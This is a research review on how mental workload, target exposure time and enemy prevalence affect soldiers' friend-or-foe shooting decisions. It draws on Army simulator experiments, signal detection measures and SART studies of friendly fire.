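# Cognitive Workload and Soldiers' Decision Accuracy in Human-Robot Teams

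## What is cognitive workload, and how is a soldier's decision scored?

Cognitive workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that their current tasks use. Military researchers study it because a soldier on foot may now have to answer a radio and watch a robot as well as fire a rifle, and an overloaded soldier may shoot badly or shoot the wrong person. For example, a soldier might be covering a street from a doorway, where both armed fighters and residents may appear at the windows opposite. Meanwhile, the squad leader is on the radio waiting for an answer, and a small screen shows live video from a scout robot two streets away. The soldier can't watch the windows and the screen at once, and has perhaps two seconds to decide whether a figure that has just appeared is a target.

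Experimenters recreate this scene in simpler form. In the doctoral dissertation *Friend/foe Identification Accuracy And Shooting Performance*, Burke (2007) had people shoot at black pop-up silhouettes but not at green ones in a simulated town, while they also looked for possible targets in pictures from an unmanned aircraft. To interpret such an experiment, one needs to know how much the extra task added to the shooter's workload and how to score the shooter's decisions to fire or hold fire.

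### Task load and workload

Task load means the demands that come from outside the person, such as the number of tasks and the time allowed for them. An experimenter can set it exactly, for example by asking people to remember three digits or six. Workload is how much effort those demands require from a particular person. Burke follows the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Peter Hancock in distinguishing the two, because task load drives workload but does not fully determine it. Workload also depends on the person's skill and how they organise the work. The same radio message takes little effort for a signaller with ten years' experience and a good deal for a recruit.

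Not everyone uses the words this way. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, reviewed 68 definitions and concluded that none is universally accepted. Some definitions concern the demand, some the effort, and some the proportion of capacity in use. The international standard ISO 10075-1 uses different terms. In it, "mental stress" covers all the outside influences on a person's mind, including task load, and "mental strain" is their immediate effect on the individual (*German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, 2026). Rao, Smalt and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Cognitive Load and Operational Performance in a Simulated Marksmanship Task*, define cognitive load as the amount of processing resources a task requires, which is close to task load. So "high workload" in an experiment's write-up may mean that the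 soldiers felt stretched, or only that the experimenters gave them more to do.

### Tasks that need the same resource

Daniel Kahneman's influential 1973 book on attention proposed that one limited pool of mental effort supports everything a person does, so a second task suffers when the first draws too much from the pool. A single pool cannot explain why people can often take on a harder version of one task without doing worse on another, provided the two tasks are different enough. Wickens (2008), in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, describes how a comparison of more than 50 studies led to a model with several separate resources, which tasks may or may not share.

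The model has four dimensions. Perceiving and thinking draw on different resources from choosing and carrying out a response. Spatial material draws on different resources from words, and hearing on different ones from sight. Within sight, focal vision (the sharp central vision used to read text and recognise objects) is separate from ambient vision, which takes in the whole visual field and helps a person walk straight. Two tasks are easier to do together the more they differ on these dimensions, though they seldom combine perfectly, since even looking and listening both need perception.

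For rough predictions, Wickens scores a pair of tasks from 0 to 8. Each task gets 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult, and the pair gets another point for every dimension on which both tasks need the same resource. If scanning the windows and watching the robot's video are both difficult, the pair gets 4 points for demand. Both tasks also need perception, spatial judgement, the eyes and focal vision, which adds 4 points for conflict, for a total of 8. Scanning the windows while listening to an easy radio message scores 4, with 3 points for demand and 1 for conflict because both tasks need perception.

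William Horrey and Wickens tested such scores on drivers in a simulator. The drivers did a second task by ear, on a head-up display or on a lower display, while driving on roads of three difficulty levels. The scores accounted for 98% of the variance in how the drivers responded to sudden hazards and 92% of the variance in the second task. Those figures come from nine conditions and from drivers, so they can't be assumed to hold for infantry. The scores failed to predict lane keeping, partly because that version of the model left out ambient vision and partly because the drivers prioritized lane keeping over everything else.

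This limitation matters for soldiers because a conflict score indicates how much two tasks will interfere but not which one will suffer. A soldier may keep shooting accurately and miss the radio message, or the reverse. The choice is not always deliberate. Wickens describes cases of misplaced attention, as when a sound pulls a person away from a more important visual task or someone fixates on one display and neglects the rest. A radio call can likewise distract a soldier from the windows at the wrong moment, even though it leaves the eyes free.

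### Effort, and the workload that performance hides

A person whose workload is below the limit of their capacity has some capacity to spare, but above that limit, which Wickens and others call the "red line", performance breaks down. A researcher cannot locate the red line from hits and misses alone, because people try harder as workload rises, so their performance does not always change with it.

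The psychologist Robert Hockey set out the best-known account of this in 1997. When a task demands more than a person can do by routine, extra effort protects performance on the main task for a time. Szalma and Teo (2012), in *Spatial and temporal task characteristics as stress*, describe Hockey's three states. An engaged person makes an effort without distress. A person under strain maintains performance, or tries to, with both effort and distress. A disengaged person has given up the goal, so effort, distress and performance all fall. Strain produces what Hockey called latent decrements, which are declines that the main-task score does not reveal. The 2022 review *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* suggests looking for them in soldiers' neglected side tasks, mental short cuts, worse moods and failing teamwork.

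Hancock and Warm (1989) had already proposed something similar in *A Dynamic Model of Stress and Sustained Attention*. In their model, people adapt successfully over a wide middle range of demand. When demand rises above or falls below that range, comfort declines first, then performance, and finally the body's ability to regulate itself. Hockey expected a gradual decline, whereas Hancock and Warm argued that a person may fail suddenly.

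Szalma and Teo tested the model by having participants watch one, two, four or eight displays for particular pairs of digits, at 8 to 20 presentations a minute. As the demands grew, reported workload and stress rose and accuracy fell, with a steep drop at the highest demands. That pattern is closer to a sudden collapse than to a gradual decline, but other results did not fit, and Szalma and Teo concluded that parts of the theory need revision. Because participants were neither shooting nor in danger, the test shows only that accuracy can collapse abruptly. The workload at which a soldier's accuracy would collapse is still unknown. In shooting experiments, an unchanged score under a second task does not prove that the task added no workload.

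Researchers therefore ask people how hard they had to work. In NASA-TLX (the Task Load Index), which Longo and colleagues found to be the most widely used questionnaire, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers then average the six ratings, using weights that each person set beforehand by comparing the six in pairs. *Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT)* (Reid, Potter and Bressler, 1989) describes the second most widely used questionnaire, in which people rate time load, mental effort load and psychological stress load on three levels each. Each person first sorts cards showing the 27 possible combinations from least to most workload, and the researchers build the scale from that order.

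Workload questionnaires are inexpensive, but they have limits. People usually fill them in after the task, when the hardest few seconds are difficult to recall separately from the rest, while sensors on the heart, eyes or scalp can take readings during the task. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006), a survey by the scale's developer of 550 studies that used or reviewed it, reports that ratings sometimes move with performance and sometimes do not, and that the field is still far from an overload threshold that would hold across tasks. A rating of 70 in one experiment and 55 in another therefore does not show which group was nearer to failure. Comparisons within one experiment, between the same people with and without a second task, are more reliable.

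### Two kinds of accuracy, two kinds of error

Decision accuracy is how often a soldier fires at enemies and holds fire on everyone else. It is separate from shooting accuracy, which is how often the shots hit what the soldier aimed at. A soldier who hits every target has still made a wrong decision if one of them was a resident.

Rao and colleagues had eight people shoot at red targets among other colours in a virtual desert. They measured shooting by the number of misses, the time from a target's appearance to the hit, and the smallest distance between the target and the line of the rifle. Other scores can mix shooting with decisions. For example, both bad decisions and bad shots lower the share of all enemies that are hit. If 100 enemies appear and a soldier fires at 85 and hits 68, shooting accuracy is 80%, but this score is 68% because the soldier never fired at the other 15.

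A soldier can decide wrongly by firing at a target that should be spared (a friendly-fire error, or error of commission) or by failing to fire at an enemy (a missed threat, or error of omission). Burke treats both as errors that can decide a battle, but friendly fire is much better documented. Burke cites a count from the 1991 Persian Gulf War in which friendly fire caused 35 of 154 American battle deaths, a figure that includes fire from tanks and aircraft as well as rifles. Historians have since disputed the classic source on missed threats, S. L. A. Marshall's 1947 claim that many soldiers in combat did not fire their weapons.

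The percentage of correct decisions combines two errors, firing on a friend and not firing on an enemy. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted in the 1950s from the problem of telling radar echoes from noise, separates them. Each figure gives the soldier some impression of hostility. These impressions vary, since a resident with a broom can look armed and a fighter can look harmless. The theory treats the impressions from friends as one bell curve and those from enemies as another of the same width, centered higher on the scale. The soldier fires when an impression passes a threshold.

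Let H be the share of enemies fired at and F the share of friends fired at. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.05) is −1.645. If the friends' curve has its centre at 0 and the threshold stands at k, then F is the part of that curve above k, which gives k = −z(F). The enemies' curve has its centre at d′, so z(H) = d′ − k. Putting the two together gives the soldier's ability to tell friend from enemy:

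d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The readiness to fire is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two curves, k − d′/2, which works out as:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A c of zero means the soldier has no bias toward firing or holding fire. A negative c means the soldier is more ready to fire, and a positive c means the soldier is more reluctant. In the following example, one soldier works without extra load, and two others respond differently to the same load.

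| Soldier | H | F | d′ | c | Enemies missed per 100 | Friends fired at per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra load | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.29 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Under load, fires readily | 0.95 | 0.15 | 2.68 | −0.30 | 5 | 15 |
| Under load, holds back | 0.85 | 0.05 | 2.68 | +0.30 | 15 | 5 |

Load has reduced both soldiers' discrimination by the same amount, from 3.29 to 2.68. If enemies and friends are equally common, the accuracy of both soldiers falls from 95% to 90%. But one of them now fires at three times as many friends as before, and the other lets three times as many enemies go. The number of each error also depends on the mix of people on the street. Among 20 enemies and 80 friendly residents, the soldier who fires readily shoots at 12 residents and misses one enemy, while the soldier who holds back shoots at 4 residents and misses three enemies.

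Whether a positive or negative c is better depends on the situation. A commander may want a positive c in a street full of residents and accept the missed threats, while a squad under close attack may want a negative one. Haste also lowers d′, because a soldier who fires sooner fires on less evidence.

The formulas need more data than many shooting experiments provide. With 20 friendly targets per soldier, an F of 0.05 and an F of 0.15 differ by only two shots. If a soldier shoots no friendly targets, F is 0 and z has no finite value, so researchers have to add a small correction, often half a shot, which itself changes d′. The formulas also assume, for convenience, that both curves have the same width. The measures d′ and c are still useful, but estimates from a handful of soldiers with few friendly targets each will be rough.

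### Controlling the robot and controlling its fire

How much the robot adds to the soldier's workload depends on who drives it. In teleoperation, the soldier steers the robot remotely by hand, using its camera, which occupies focal vision and at least one hand almost continuously. In supervisory control, the soldier gives the robot a goal, such as a corner to reach and a road to observe, and steps in only when something goes wrong. Many systems combine the two, so that the robot drives itself over easy ground and the soldier takes over at, for example, a doorway. Supervisory control frees the soldier's hands, but the soldier still has to notice when to step in, and Hart points out that monitoring that seems undemanding can receive very high workload ratings.

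An armed robot that drives itself may still need a person to decide on each shot. Under human approval, the system fires only after a person agrees, while under human veto it fires unless a person stops it in time. If the soldier is busy with the radio and does nothing, a robot under approval holds its fire, and the likely error is a missed threat. A robot under veto shoots, and if the software has targeted a resident, the result is a friendly-fire error.

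## Does a second mental task make soldiers shoot worse or at the wrong target?

A soldier who is busy with the radio may not stop a robot's shot in time, and the same distraction could also worsen the soldier's own shooting. The US Army Research Laboratory at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland began to test this about 25 years ago. Scribner and Harper (2001) ran its first experiment, described in *The Effects of Mental Workload*, with 16 Marines aged 18 to 25. Scribner and Harper noted that nobody had yet studied shooting under mental load.

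The Marines stood in a foxhole that supported the rifle, an M16A2 with iron sights, and fired at 24 silhouettes that popped up for 4 seconds each, 50 to 300 metres away. Half of the silhouettes were olive drab and represented enemies, and the other half had a white circle on the chest and represented friends. In some runs the Marines also solved addition problems that they heard, and in others they had to remember and recall information that they heard about the situation. Both tasks had three levels of difficulty, and the Marines also did them without shooting, as a baseline.

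Burke, who reviewed the experiment a few years later, reports that the Marines hit as many targets and chose them as well with a second task as without one. But they did significantly worse on both the arithmetic and the memory task while shooting than at baseline. They gave shooting priority, which is probably what an instructor would want, but it is a problem if they miss a message about where the friendly patrol has gone.

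In *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Target Characteristics on Soldier Shooting Performance*, Scribner (2002) then made it harder to choose the right target. Twelve mechanized infantry soldiers aged 18 to 34 fired from the same position at the same distances, again at 12 enemies and 12 friends, but the circle on a friend's chest was now either white or grey, and targets stayed up for 4, 3 or 2 seconds. The second task was spoken arithmetic at a single level of difficulty. Scribner told the soldiers to keep up their shooting performance even if their arithmetic suffered.

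This time the extra task did affect which targets soldiers shot at. When friends were hard to tell from enemies, the soldiers fired at 7.0% of the friendly targets while doing arithmetic and at 1.6% without it, according to Burke. In a run with 12 friendly targets, that is a little under one friend shot at per soldier with the arithmetic, and about one in every five runs without it. The increase was statistically significant, but it comes from a small number of shots by a dozen people.

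It is also unclear what kind of failure the arithmetic caused. Scribner recorded hits, reaction times and friendly targets engaged, but separating sensitivity (d′) from response bias (c) also requires the share of enemies that the soldiers fired at, whether or not they hit them. Without that figure, one cannot tell whether adding numbers made it harder for the soldiers to see the grey circle or made them readier to shoot at anything that popped up. A clearer marking would help in the first case, and stricter rules for opening fire would help in the second.

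### Arithmetic, choice and exposure time in one experiment

Scribner's experiment combined a harder choice with shorter exposures. At the same laboratory, Kerick and Allender (2004) separated such factors in *Effects of Cognitive Workload on Decision Accuracy, Shooting Performance, and Cortical Activity*. Seventeen Marines and one Army Ranger each shot through eight scenarios, which covered every combination of three factors: whether participants only shot or also did arithmetic, whether the targets were all enemies or half enemies and half friends, and whether each target stayed up for 2 to 4 seconds or 4 to 6 seconds.

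Kerick and Allender used a simulator that reproduced an outdoor range at Aberdeen, with an infrared emitter on an M16A2, mechanical recoil and surround sound. Enemy targets were brown and friendly ones olive. In each scenario, 36 targets appeared one at a time, about every 10 seconds, at left, centre or right and at distances of 50 to 300 metres. In the arithmetic scenarios, the soldiers heard a problem 1 to 3 seconds before each target and answered aloud as fast as they could without letting their shooting suffer. In a ninth scenario, they answered 30 problems without shooting. They wore an electrode cap throughout, and after each scenario they rated their workload with SWAT and their stress on a separate scale. The order of scenarios varied between soldiers so that practice and tiredness would not favour one condition.

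| Measure | Exposure cut from 4–6 s to 2–4 s | Arithmetic added to shooting |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly-fire errors | 0.62% to 2.93% | no significant change |
| Targets hit | 58.9% to 36.4% | no significant change |
| Time to fire | 3.30 s to 2.73 s | no significant change |
| Arithmetic answers correct | 65.4% to 58.7% | no significant change from arithmetic alone |
| Rated workload | 27.4 to 39.3 | 19.8 to 46.9 |
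| Rated stress | 15.9 to 21.6 | 13.7 to 23.8 |

Shorter exposures worsened every score in the table except time to fire, which improved because the soldiers had to shoot sooner. Arithmetic more than doubled the rated workload but did not change the performance scores. Kerick and Allender concluded that time stress had the most profound and widespread effects on both workload and performance. Their figures support this for performance but not for workload, since arithmetic added 27 points to the rating and the shorter exposure added 12. Their abstract gives the friend-or-foe choice, not the arithmetic, as the other source of workload, but the ratings they report are for the arithmetic.

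The short exposures can explain much of the fall in hits without any psychological effect. With long exposures, the soldiers took 3.3 seconds on average to fire. If the short exposures were spread evenly between 2 and 4 seconds, about two thirds of those targets would have dropped by then. Even at the hurried pace of 2.7 seconds, more than a third would have dropped. The score is the percentage of targets hit, so it seems to count an enemy that dropped before the soldier could fire as a miss.

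With short exposures, the soldiers unexpectedly hit more targets when friends and enemies were mixed (39.3%) than when all were enemies (33.5%), and they also got more sums right (63.8% against 53.6%). This may be because friendly targets need no aiming, so the soldiers had about twice as long between shots in the mixed scenarios. But with long exposures, they hit fewer targets in the mixed scenarios (56.5%) than in the enemy-only ones (61.3%), which the extra time between shots does not explain.

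Soldiers may shoot differently in a simulator than with live ammunition, so the simulator hit rates of 36% and 59% in Kerick and Allender's experiment may not match the same soldiers' rates on a real range. The contrast between conditions within the experiment does not depend on the two rates matching. Scribner, Wiley and Harper (2007) compared live and simulated fire at the same laboratory three years later, in *A Comparison of Live and Simulated Fire Soldier Shooting Performance*.

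### How many friends did the soldiers shoot at?

Friendly fire rose nearly fivefold, from 0.62% to 2.93%, but the increase is less alarming when converted to a number of shots. Kerick and Allender do not state the denominator for these percentages, but it can be worked out from their study design.

Only four of the eight scenarios contained friendly targets, two with short exposures and two with long ones. Half of the 36 targets in each of these were friendly, so each soldier saw 36 friendly targets at each exposure time, and the 18 soldiers together saw 648. The published error rates of 2.93% for short exposures and 0.62% for long ones match 19 and 4 errors out of 648. If those counts are right, the soldiers fired at friendly targets 23 times in all. They did so about once each on average with short exposures, and at least 14 of the 18 never did so with long ones.

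Another reading fits the figures equally well. If Kerick and Allender divided by all 1,296 targets in those scenarios, including enemies, the soldiers made 38 errors with short exposures and 8 with long ones. The soldiers would then have fired at 5.9% of the friendly targets with short exposures, or about two per soldier, and 1.2% with long ones.

Kerick and Allender report that the arithmetic had no significant effect, but they give no counts for that comparison. Although there were only 23 errors in total, a rough calculation suggests that an effect as large as Scribner's should have shown up. If arithmetic had multiplied friendly fire by the factor Scribner observed, a little over four, about 19 errors would have come in scenarios with arithmetic and 4 in scenarios without it. If each error were equally likely to come in either kind of scenario, a split that uneven would occur about 3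 times in 1,000.

The experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. If arithmetic had doubled the soldiers' friendly fire, the split would have been about 15 to 8, and chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about one time in five. This calculation probably overstates the experiment's ability to detect a doubling, because it treats the errors as independent, when one careless soldier may have made several. Kerick and Allender's result is therefore good evidence against a fourfold increase in friendly fire in this kind of task, but hardly any evidence against a doubling, which a commander would want to know about.

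### What the soldiers' brains were doing

The soldiers' ratings reflected the demands of the arithmetic, even though their scores did not. Kerick and Allender also used an electrode cap to record electroencephalography (EEG), which does not rely on the soldiers' own reports. EEG measures electrical rhythms at the scalp, which researchers sort by frequency. In earlier studies of self-paced target shooting, the alpha rhythm (8 to 13 cycles a second) over the left side of the head grew stronger in the last second before the shot, and more so in better marksmen. Researchers took this as a sign that skilled shooters stop thinking about anything unnecessary for the shot.

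In Kerick and Allender's experiment, alpha over the left temple rose less when the soldiers were doing arithmetic (a peak of 2.66 decibels against 3.19) and when they had to tell friends from enemies (2.68 against 3.17). They concluded that the soldiers had either switched strategy or worked harder to keep their performance up. Hockey's account of effort predicts this pattern, in which a person under strain protects the main task, with losses elsewhere.

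*Event-Related Cortical Dynamics of Soldiers During Shooting* (Kerick, Hatfield and Allender, 2007), the journal version of the work, supports part of this. It again reports a smaller rise in alpha with the second task, though now over the left central region of the scalp. It also reports that the theta rhythm (4 to 7 cycles a second), which it links to taking in the target, peaked later when the soldiers had sums to do. This would mean that they took longer to register the target. In the 2004 version, theta was stronger when exposures were short, but in 2007 it was stronger when the soldiers had to choose between friend and enemy.

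Even that result has more than one explanation. The soldiers doing sums were also listening to a voice and speaking their answers, and both change the scalp signal whether or not the person is straining. The recordings lend some support to the workload ratings, but they can't show by themselves how close the soldiers were to the limit of their capacity.

### When the second task gives way

Burke's first experiment, published in 2007, tested this on students at the University of Central Florida. They sat in front of a large screen with a rifle resting on sandbags, and three silhouettes at a time appeared for 3 seconds. Friends held an M-16 and enemies held an AK-47. Half of the trials included one enemy, and the rest showed only friends. The students also heard combinations of a battalion number and a compass direction over headphones, and pressed one of three extra triggers on the rifle to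 show whether each matched a combination they had learned beforehand. They had to remember none, two or four combinations.

Neither the memory task nor its difficulty had a significant effect on shooting. The students did worse on the memory task when an enemy was among the silhouettes than when all three were friends, and worse with four combinations than with two. They also reported more mental effort as the number of combinations grew. Burke suggests that in the hardest condition some students may have stopped attending to the memory task and focused only on shooting.

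The experiment gives less evidence about friendly fire than its title suggests, because Burke scored the share of enemies that the students correctly identified and hit, and reports no separate count of friends shot. The dissertation does not state how many students took part. Its NASA-TLX result for this experiment is also unusable, because it concerns time pressure, which Burke varied only in the second experiment, and has the same statistics as the second experiment's result. *Friend/Foe Identification And Shooting Performance* (Burke, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2007), a conference paper from the same work, reports that shooting performance declined as workload rose, but the dissertation's first experiment showed no significant decline.

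Burke's students, who were not soldiers and had a different kind of second task, showed the same pattern that Scribner and Harper saw in Marines six years earlier. Kerick and Allender's soldiers differed slightly. They answered the sums about as accurately while shooting as they did without shooting, so they don't appear to have dropped the arithmetic. They gave some of it up only when the exposures became short, and their share of correct answers fell by nearly seven points.

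### Slower shots and worse choices

Extra mental work can also slow shooters down. Simon, Buckley and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Load Impairs Time to Initiate and Complete Shooting Tasks*, tested 32 healthy cadets from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. The cadets did four simulated shooting tasks that began with a movement: a 180-degree turn, a walk, or a landing from a jump with or without extra weight. They did each task both on its own and with sounds and images that told them which response to make and which to hold back.

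The cadets started and finished shooting later when they had decisions to make. In the task that began with a turn, they took 4.29 seconds to start without decisions and 5.09 seconds with them, a delay of 0.8 seconds, or 19%. The decisions were part of the shooting task, not a separate task such as arithmetic, so this comparison is closer to Kerick and Allender's comparison of all-enemy and mixed scenarios than to their comparison of shooting with and without arithmetic.

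Psychologists who study police shootings have found a larger effect on the decision itself. In *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*, Singh, Axt and colleagues (2020) showed 139 University of Chicago students, none of them Black, photographs of Black and White men holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone or wallet. The object took up about 0.2% of the image. The students had 630 milliseconds to press a key marked "shoot" or one marked "don't shoot". Just before each man appeared, they heard a number. In the low-load condition they ignored it. In the medium-load condition they said aloud whether it was above or below 5, and in the high-load condition whether it was higher or lower than the previous number. About half of the students had first practised the shooting task for 116 trials.

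The medium-load task made the students much worse at telling armed men from unarmed ones, and the high-load task did not make them significantly worse than that. Taking Black and White targets together, unpractised students shot 18.5% of the unarmed men when they could ignore the voice and 27% under high load. The share of armed men they failed to shoot rose from 14.5% to 24.5%. Practised students did somewhat better under load, but their error rates also rose, from 16.5% to 20.5% for unarmed men and from 14.5% to 22.5% for armed ones. Since both kinds of error increased, load mainly reduced d′ and did not simply make the students readier to shoot.

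The study mainly examined racial bias in c, the readiness to shoot. Without load, practised students used nearly the same threshold for Black and White men, as police officers had in earlier work with this task. Under high load they again needed less evidence to shoot a Black man than a White one. Singh and colleagues conclude that practice had taught the students to look carefully at the object in the man's hand, rather than making the unbiased choice automatic, and that the number task used up the effort this takes. The same may be true of soldiers, who also learn to look at the hands and may have strong expectations about who is dangerous in a particular town. Nobody has run this test on soldiers choosing between residents and fighters.

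The experiment tested students who had two thirds of a second to press a key, which is very different from infantry firing rifles at 200 metres. But unlike the Army's series, it had a fairly large sample (122 participants analysed) and errors common enough to count reliably, partly because of the short deadline.

### Why the experiments disagree

Arithmetic raised friendly fire about fourfold in Scribner's experiment but had no detectable effect in Kerick and Allender's. Numbers spoken over a loudspeaker worsened the decisions of students in Chicago but had no measurable effect on how students in Florida shot. Rare errors and small samples explain some of the disagreement, because when a dozen soldiers each shoot at a friend about once or never, the ratio can be large or small mostly by chance. Four differences between the experiments probably explain more of it.

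The experiments differed in how hard the friends were to recognise. Scribner's soldiers had to find a grey circle on the chest of a silhouette up to 300 metres away, through iron sights. Kerick and Allender coloured the targets brown or olive, and the students in Chicago had to judge a tiny object. In Scribner and Harper's experiment, the friends wore a white circle, and the Marines chose their targets as well with a second task as without one. Mental load seems to worsen decisions when the target is already hard to identify. This makes sense if a person under load has less capacity for a second look, which a clear target does not need. But no experiment in the Army's series varied the visibility of the marking alone, over several levels, with enough soldiers to show the relationship.

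Another difference is when the second task arrives. Kerick and Allender's soldiers heard a problem 1 to 3 seconds before the target appeared and fired about 3 seconds after it appeared. That gave them about 5 seconds from the start of the problem to the shot, so they could finish the sum before dealing with the target. The Chicago students heard the number at most 0.6 seconds before the man appeared and had to answer during the same trial, so the two tasks overlapped. Under Wickens's model of separate resources, a spoken sum should interfere little with a visual search, but the two tasks still compete if both require thought at the same moment.

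The experiments also differ in how far participants could neglect the second task. Singh and colleagues excluded from their analysis the seven students who got more than 20% of the number judgements wrong, and others who too often failed to respond in the shooting task, because results from a student who ignores one task don't show how well people do both. The Army's researchers told soldiers to put shooting first, which is realistic but encourages soldiers to protect the score that the experimenters care about most. An unchanged shooting score then shows that soldiers can keep up their shooting if they are free to neglect something else. It doesn't show what happens when they can't neglect it, for instance because a radio message is telling them that the men in the next building are on their own side.

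The last difference is effort, which is also the least well measured. Each of Kerick and Allender's scenarios lasted about 6 minutes, with a target every 10 seconds. A motivated Marine can probably make up for a workload rated 47 for that long by trying harder. Experiments on mental fatigue test the effect of longer effort by having people do hard mental work before they shoot.

Experience may reduce the effort needed to do a second task. In *Military experience predicts military multitasking better than laboratory measures in officer cadets* (Hilla, Stefani and colleagues, 2025), cadets at the German armed forces' university in Munich decided whether to shoot or hold fire in a simulated operation while they solved arithmetic problems and remembered radio signals. The analysis covered 36 cadets, who had served for three years on average and half of whom were infantry. Their performance did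 not decline when they did several things at once, and it improved during the session. Cadets who had served longer performed better. Scores on a laboratory multitasking test and on working memory were only weakly linked to performance in the operation, so the Army could not easily use such tests to pick out the soldiers who cope best. The link with experience is a correlation in a small group, and longer service may go along with other differences, such as the kind of people who stay.

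### Time to fire matters more than a second task

Shortening the time targets were exposed affected performance more than anything else Kerick and Allender varied, and Burke's second experiment, in which cadets watched a drone feed while shooting, gave the same ranking. Aim depends on time because, after first swinging the rifle toward a target, the shooter lines up the sights through small corrections, and less time allows fewer of them (*Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision*, 2026).

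The time available also affects decisions that involve no aiming. Burke describes a 1998 study in which Ahituv and colleagues had Israeli Air Force commanders allocate defences against an air attack. Commanders with unlimited time did better in all three types of scenario, from the simplest to the hardest, and suffered fewer ground attacks. Burke also cites findings that people short of time switch to simpler ways of deciding. A soldier might, for example, fire at any figure in a window without waiting to see what it is holding.

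These results do not prove that time pressure always harms shooting more than a second mental task does. Kerick and Allender cut the average target exposure from 5 seconds to 3, which left soldiers too little time to engage many targets, while the mental task was only one sum every 10 seconds. Harder sums and a half-second cut in exposure might have reversed the ranking. Exposure time and arithmetic difficulty have no common scale, so the size of one change can't be matched to the other.

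A mental task and a short target exposure could also combine to make soldiers fire too late. Kerick and Allender's soldiers took 3.3 seconds to fire when they were not hurried. If a mental task had delayed them by the 0.8 seconds that Simon and colleagues measured in cadets, they would have fired after 4.1 seconds, soon enough for nearly all targets that stay up for 4 to 6 seconds but too late for every target that stays up for 2 to 4. Arithmetic caused no such delay in Kerick and Allender's experiment, perhaps because the problem always came first and left time to answer it. A radio call can come just as a figure appears.

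## Why do soldiers fire at people they should spare?

In the Army's friend-or-foe experiments, half of the targets were friends, so a soldier had no reason to expect that the next one would be an enemy. In a firefight, nearly everyone who comes into view may be an enemy. A soldier who has just shot at eight figures in a row has the rifle up and a finger on the trigger when the ninth appears, and firing has become the default. If the ninth is a comrade, the soldier has to notice this and stop a movement already under way. Psychologists call the ability to stop such a movement response inhibition. When it fails, a soldier can shoot someone they have correctly recognised as a friend.

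### When most of the figures are enemies

*Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (Wilson, Head and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Students with little or no firearm experience cleared one floor of a building with an infrared gun. Nine research assistants waited in different parts of the floor, playing friends or enemies, and only the enemies wore hats. All of them aimed at the student and fired after about a second, so the hat was the only way to tell friend from enemy. Each student went round the floor four times in each of three conditions, for 36 encounters per condition, and enemies made up 11%, 50% or 89% of those encounters.

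Eight students took part, and the analysis covers seven. They fired at 3.6% of friends when enemies were rare, 4.8% when friends and enemies were equally common, and 23.5% when enemies made up 89% of the total. They fired at every enemy. The rise in friendly fire was statistically significant, but results varied widely between students. Each student also met only four friends in the 89% condition, so firing at one changed a student's error rate by 25 percentage points.

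When 89% of the targets were enemies, a student met four friends and shot at about one. When enemies were rare, a student met 32 friends and also shot at about one. The risk to each friend was more than six times as high when most targets were enemies. This increase came somewhere between 50% and 89% enemies, which may help explain why friendly fire was so rare in the Army's experiments, where half of the targets were friends.

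*Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task* (Wilson, Head and Helton, 2013) first described a second experiment, which gave the experimenters more control. Thirteen students stood still and aimed at a doorway 5.8 metres away. Every 4 seconds, a research assistant in a balaclava stepped into the doorway for about 1.5 seconds, wearing a cap that faced forwards for a friend and backwards for an enemy. Each 12-minute run had 180 appearances. The students fired at 1.2% of the friends when 11% of the appearances were enemies, and at 32.7% when 89% were. This time the number of friends shot at also rose, from about two per student to six or seven, even though far fewer friends appeared.

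The students also fired sooner when enemies were common, after 1.11 seconds on average rather than 1.25. Students who fired sooner tended to shoot more friends, a speed-accuracy trade-off. The correlation between time to fire and friendly-fire errors was −0.64, but with 13 people, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.9. The students also rated their workload higher when enemies were common, at 60 out of 100 compared with 55, although the figures looked the same and came at the same pace. Wilson and colleagues attribute the extra load to the effort of holding back from firing.

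### The same error on a computer

Wilson and colleagues also gave the students a comparable computer test, the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART). Digits from 1 to 9 flash up one at a time, a little over a second apart, and the person responds to every digit except 3. The students responded by pulling the trigger of the same gun, which rested on their laps. They fired at 55.4% of the 3s. When the rule was reversed and they had to respond only to the 3s, they responded wrongly to 0.3% of the other digits. Again the faster students made more errors, with a correlation of −0.78 between response time and errors.

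Some psychologists explain these errors by mind-wandering, since a person who has stopped paying attention will press for a 3 as they would for any other number. Wilson and colleagues reject that explanation, and their first experiment somewhat supports their view. The students shot the most friends when enemies were common, yet they rated themselves as more focused on the task then (86 out of 100) than when enemies were rare (78).

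Wilson and colleagues suggest that the test could indicate how likely a soldier is to commit friendly fire. They show that the two tasks produce the same pattern in a group, but they do not report whether the same students pressed for the 3s and shot friends. In *Examining cognition in action*, Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues (2025) tested this on 356 American soldiers from 45 squads at two Army installations. The soldiers did the SART and, in a separate session, a drill with a realistic simulated rifle, in which 25 armed figures and 5 unarmed ones appeared for one second each. The soldiers fired at 29% of the unarmed figures at one installation and 22% at the other.

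Soldiers who did better on the SART held their fire more often, but the link was weak. The correlation was 0.22 at one installation, 0.17 at the other and 0.18 when pooled, so the test accounts for about 3% of the differences between soldiers. The true link is probably somewhat stronger, because a drill with only five unarmed figures measures each soldier crudely. Even so, a commander who used the test to pick out risky soldiers would miss many who go on to shoot the wrong person. Researchers still use the test as a stand-in for shooting decisions. For example, *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation* (2026) counted SART errors during a military exercise because they resemble the decision to shoot or hold fire.

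### Shooting after 49 minutes of mental work

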